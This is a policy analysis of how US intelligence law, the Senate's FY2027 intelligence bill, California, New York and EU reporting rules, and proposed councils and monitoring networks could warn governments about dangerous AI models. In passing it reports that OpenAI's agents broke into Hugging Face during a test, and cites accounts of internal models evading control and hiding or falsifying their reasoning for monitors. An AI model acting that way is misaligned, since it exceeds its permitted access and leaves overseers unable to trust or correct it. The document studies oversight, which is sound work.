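American intelligence law gives special protection to "US persons", a term that covers most companies incorporated in the United States as well as citizens and permanent residents. Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence, lets agencies collect information about US persons only for certain purposes and under rules that the Attorney General has approved. Agencies can read what a company publishes and accept what it chooses to tell them. But the government generally needs a court order to tap a company's communications inside the country for foreign intelligence, and it must show probable cause that the company is acting for a foreign power. Training a dangerous model does not make a company a foreign agent. An American agency also may not ask a British one to do what the executive order forbids.

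The limits exist because of past abuses. The Church Committee, which reviewed Colby's questions in the 1970s, also found that the NSA had obtained copies of millions of Americans' telegrams and that the CIA had opened their letters.

S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence bill for 2027, would tighten some of these limits. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the bill would narrow the legal definition of intelligence to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, and stop the Department of Homeland Security's intelligence office from collecting information on US persons. Five Republican senators add that agencies had drifted into "purely domestic activities" under President Biden. Another section states that the Director of National Intelligence has no police or subpoena powers. As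 Director, Jay Clayton could therefore make American AI models the top intelligence priority but could not order a company to answer a question about them.

Some regulators have powers that spies lack. The Federal Trade Commission, whose chairman leads the Super Intelligence Force with Clayton, can order companies to answer written questions without accusing them of anything. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI, about the effects of companion chatbots on children. But the commission's job is to protect consumers and competition, so a company might challenge an order to disclose how well its model could design a virus.

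### What section 701 would do

Section 701 of S. 4615 superficially resembles an early warning system for AI. It would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center run a three-year pilot programme to share secret intelligence with AI developers about foreign attempts to steal models, sabotage training data, or use American AI for hacking, propaganda, surveillance or weapons. Companies could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or limit such activity.

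Under the section, companies could also tell the government what they notice about foreign attacks on their systems. Anything they shared would be exempt from federal and state disclosure laws.

The U.S. Senate bill does not let the programme set standards, requirements or even best practices for developing AI, and section 701 does not authorise new collection on US persons. The bill's definition of threat information leaves out dangers that arise inside an American company without foreign involvement. No foreign government took part when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the incident would have fallen outside the programme.

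Only developers that supply the intelligence agencies or the Defense Department could take part, so a developer without such contracts would get nothing, even if its models were very dangerous. The bill also requires each participant to be "a United States citizen". That is an odd requirement for a company, and Congress would probably need to clarify it.

The programme could still be valuable, because a company that knows a foreign intelligence service is trying to steal its newest model can guard the model better. But it would not warn the government about what the models can do.

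Section 709 comes closer to an intelligence requirement. Under it, the Director of National Intelligence would have to assess the risks of certain AI exports at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed them. The section therefore specifies who must do the assessment, which decision it informs and when it is due, but the assessment concerns foreign buyers rather than the developer.

The committee approved the bill by 14 votes to 3 in May 2026, and the U.S. Senate had recorded no vote on it by early September. ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee approved its own version in July. The two bills could still become law as part of a larger one, since Congress passed the previous year's act inside the annual defence bill, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's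 *Cotton, Warner Statements on Passage of Intelligence Authorization Act* (2025). Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026) reports that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill for 2027 by mid-October 2026.

If section 701 became law on 1 January 2027, the NSA would have until the end of June to start the pilot. Congress might not receive the required evaluation until spring 2030.

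### What companies must report

The law can also require companies to report certain things themselves. California, New York and the EU have passed such laws for the most capable models.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Who receives reports | The state's emergency services office | A new office in the financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
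| Deadline after an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm |

The definitions of a reportable incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. In California, a loss of control counts as a critical incident if it causes death or injury. Deception can count without an injury, but only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, does so outside a test designed to provoke this, and materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and lawyers could dispute whether it met the deception definition, since the agents were taking a test designed to provoke hacking, not deception. An early warning system should receive reports of such cases before that dispute is resolved.

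Large developers must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. This is one of the few rules that cover models a company has not released. But the company writes the assessment, and a model it starts using just after one summary could run for almost three months before the next. The emergency services office cannot order the company to stop using the model.

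The European Commission has stronger powers. It can demand documents and access to a model, and fine a company that refuses. However, the EU's AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market and largely excludes those a company uses only internally.

These rules may also change. The Trump administration has tried to override state AI laws, which it considers a burden on the industry.

### Models that outsiders have not seen

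Companies also voluntarily let some outsiders test models, which is the most direct way to learn what a model can do before its release. Bollinger and colleagues write that the UK AI Security Institute has closer access than any other independent body, but that this access depends on the companies' goodwill. The institute cannot make a company hand over a particular model or delay its release.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a November 2026 Axios report, gave evidence of how much testers might be missing. Based on more than two dozen sources, it described internal models far more powerful than the public ones. The sources said these models had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote misleading versions of it for the people monitoring them. Some employees thought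 the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back.

So many sources make it hard to dismiss the report as one unhappy employee's view, although the most worried people may also have been the most willing to talk. The public account contains no test results, so readers cannot tell whether the model escaped its controls in closer to one run in ten or one in 10,000, which would be very different problems. The article could help an official work out what to ask, but it doesn't contain enough information to decide what to do.

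Mills reports that people inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep the strongest models for internal use only. This would make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but it would also prevent many outside checks, which start when a company shares a model externally. Under the June 2026 order, for example, the government gets early access before a model goes to other trusted partners, so a company that never planned to share a model would not trigger that access.

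Employees are one of the few sources on such models. California protects staff who report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The protection covers employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed a danger might not qualify. It does not cover talking to journalists. If staff do go to the press, competitors and foreign governments learn of the problem at the same time as the officials who might act on it.

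Public records can fill some gaps. Anthropic first disclosed that it had met its own research threshold in a share prospectus, where misleading investors can have legal consequences. Planning applications and power contracts can reveal a new data centre long before it opens. Everyone could tell from an unreleased model's proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Anthropic had a model that was very good at mathematics, but not whether the company could control it.

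Foreign intelligence is best suited to monitoring foreign developers. It may also reveal something about American ones by accident, for instance if the NSA intercepts a report by a foreign spy who has stolen an American company's test results. Agencies must then follow rules on what they keep and whom they tell, and they usually hide an American company's name unless the reader needs it. Such intercepts would be a poor basis for regular monitoring, since they are available only after a foreign spy has succeeded.

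### Earlier proposals and what became of them

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments continuously measure what AI systems can do and how people use them. They predicted that otherwise the gap between what companies and governments knew would widen, and that policymakers would be caught by surprise and write hurried laws. They did not want governments to seek more access than an ordinary customer would have. That limit was reasonable when the main worry was biased or harmful products already on sale, but monitoring within it would not help much with models that no customer can buy.

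A 2024 proposal borrowed coordinated disclosure from cybersecurity, where people who find a software flaw tell those who can fix it before telling the public. Developers and outside researchers would report a dangerous AI capability to one government coordinator, who would pass the report to the agencies best able to prepare a defence. A report of a hacking capability might go to the agency that protects power grids, and one on biology to the health department.

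The United States had by then adopted a limited version of government reporting. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Commerce Department's standards centre still runs voluntary tests, and the June 2026 order resembles coordinated disclosure but covers only hacking. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June to establish the centre in law. No publicly known federal office receives reports on every kind of dangerous capability and passes them to the agencies that could respond.

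### A weekly council with one person in charge

Jen Easterly, who led the cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposed an AI risks council in the Oman Observer in August 2026. Technical leaders from the AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials every week to discuss incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including any in China. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what to do if it were true.

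After each meeting, the council would write a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario, the gaps in its knowledge, and possible responses. The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who could order more government testing, call an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says this needs no new agency or law. A similar group at CISA persuaded rival companies to share information about cyberattacks, but it lacked a regular schedule and anyone with the authority to act.

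The proposal's best feature is that everyone would know whose job it was to respond. A council might also have spread the lessons of the summer's incidents faster. Anthropic searched its old tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and the council could have asked every participating company to do the same that week.

A council probably would not have prevented the break-in itself. OpenAI's own leaders had not recognised the danger in June, so the company's representative would have had little to report. A council can combine only the signs that companies have noticed and are willing to share.

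Asking every week for the most dangerous plausible scenario also risks producing the "worst case" estimates that Kent warned against. If the council produced three alarming scenarios a week, the official would receive about 150 a year and might stop reading them carefully. Requiring evidence against each scenario and recording how many came true should help. The powers Easterly lists do not include ordering a company to stop training or using a model. For that, the official would need the company's agreement or some other legal power.

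### What happened when people practised

RAND has tested how people might respond to such news in an exercise led by a simulated National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise. Participants first read intelligence reports that China would spend $200 billion to achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the second round, a leading American company said it had crossed a performance threshold that it believed amounted to AGI, and asked for government support.

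The participants had to judge whether either claim was technically credible. They wanted the government to have the expertise to do so quickly and an agreed way to work with AI companies. Without these, an official in a real crisis could lose weeks finding experts and negotiating access.

They also disagreed about what the news meant. People who thought falling behind China was the greater danger tended to favour speeding up American development or slowing China's. Those more worried about the safety of AI were more willing to give up some advantage in exchange for an understanding with China. Their views on how much time was left depended partly on how they defined artificial general intelligence. A requirement could settle the definition beforehand, but not how officials should respond to the answer. The same warning might lead one official to pause a project and another to give it more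 money.

Six runs of one invented scenario suggest that officials should rehearse deciding how to respond as well as collecting intelligence, because a disagreement over aims could use up all the time an early warning gained. However, the runs cannot show how a real administration would behave.

Governments may have less time to act than it appears. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists 15 ways in which they could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates only four as reversible. One of the hardest to reverse is training a catastrophically dangerous model. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it may take only a few. The leading open models fit in about one terabyte, which can be copied over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. Once a dangerous model has been trained, it might be impossible to prove to another country that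 no copies remain.

If that is right, some warnings must come before training to be useful, and a test just before release is much too late. Barnett adds that nobody may recognise the point of no return and therefore recommends caution. The ratings are one researcher's judgments, and they concern strict international limits on AI. A government with a more modest aim, such as repairing software before criminals get a new model, could still use a later warning.

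### Objections to secret monitoring

Civil libertarians have good reason to worry about intelligence agencies watching American AI companies. An inquiry into a model's abilities could easily expand to the researchers who built it, their foreign colleagues and the customers who use it. One option is to have civilian regulators with narrow legal powers handle domestic inquiries, and to have them ask for test results and security records instead of people's messages. That would be slower than spying and would leave gaps, but people could challenge the government's demands in court.

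Secrecy also makes it hard to hold anyone responsible. If the council's official ignored a classified warning, the public would never know unless something happened, and even then might learn of the warning only through an inquiry years later. Some details need protection, such as how to exploit a weakness in encryption. But the government could tell a congressional committee about every warning and publish how many it had received, how quickly someone answered each one, and what kind of action followed.

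Companies have reasons to report as little as possible. Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year. One monitors its models well and finds eight, while the other finds two. If both report honestly, the more careful company will look four times as dangerous. Confidential reporting, as in section 701, reduces this penalty but gives the public less information. Regulators could instead judge companies partly on how they look for incidents, and plant harmless test incidents to see how many each company finds.

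The government may also want to use the dangerous capabilities it monitors. The NSA helps decide which AI models are dangerously good at hacking, and it also hacks foreign networks itself. It reportedly sought a first look at the AI companies' discoveries about encryption. American officials already have a process for deciding whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it secret for spying. Section 710 of S. 4615 would have the director of the NSA assess whether this process works for AI vulnerabilities. The NSA has the expertise, but it should not be the only judge of when secrecy is justified, because it gains from secrecy.

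### The case for watching from outside

Bollinger and colleagues at Arcadia Impact propose an international network of researchers, charities, journalists and government AI institutes that would use shared standards to monitor public evidence of loss of control over AI. The network would not regulate companies or respond to emergencies. They compare its role to the IAEA's use of public information to supplement its nuclear inspections. They want its funding to come from outside the AI industry.

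Their main argument is about independence. They note that monitoring led by national security agencies tends to look for foreign adversaries and neglect AI systems that institutions have installed domestically. Section 701 has this limitation. They also treat companies' safety reports as statements by an interested party, which may be accurate but still need checking. Companies can have reasons to hide things, and also to exaggerate, because a dramatic story about an AI system can impress investors.

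The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research group, runs an observatory that has already collected hundreds of incidents from conversations and other material users posted online. A network could spread such work across many groups and countries, though funding would be a problem. One expert interviewed for the Arcadia paper described teams in an older field, the detection of faked videos, as "hanging on by a thread".

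The 12 traces in the Arcadia paper would reveal least about models that never leave their developer's network. Bollinger and colleagues therefore also want laws that require incident reports and give designated oversight bodies access to private records, such as cloud providers' logs. A public network could not order a company to stop a test, but it could publish dated warnings. If the responsible official did nothing, Congress and the press would know what information had been available and when.
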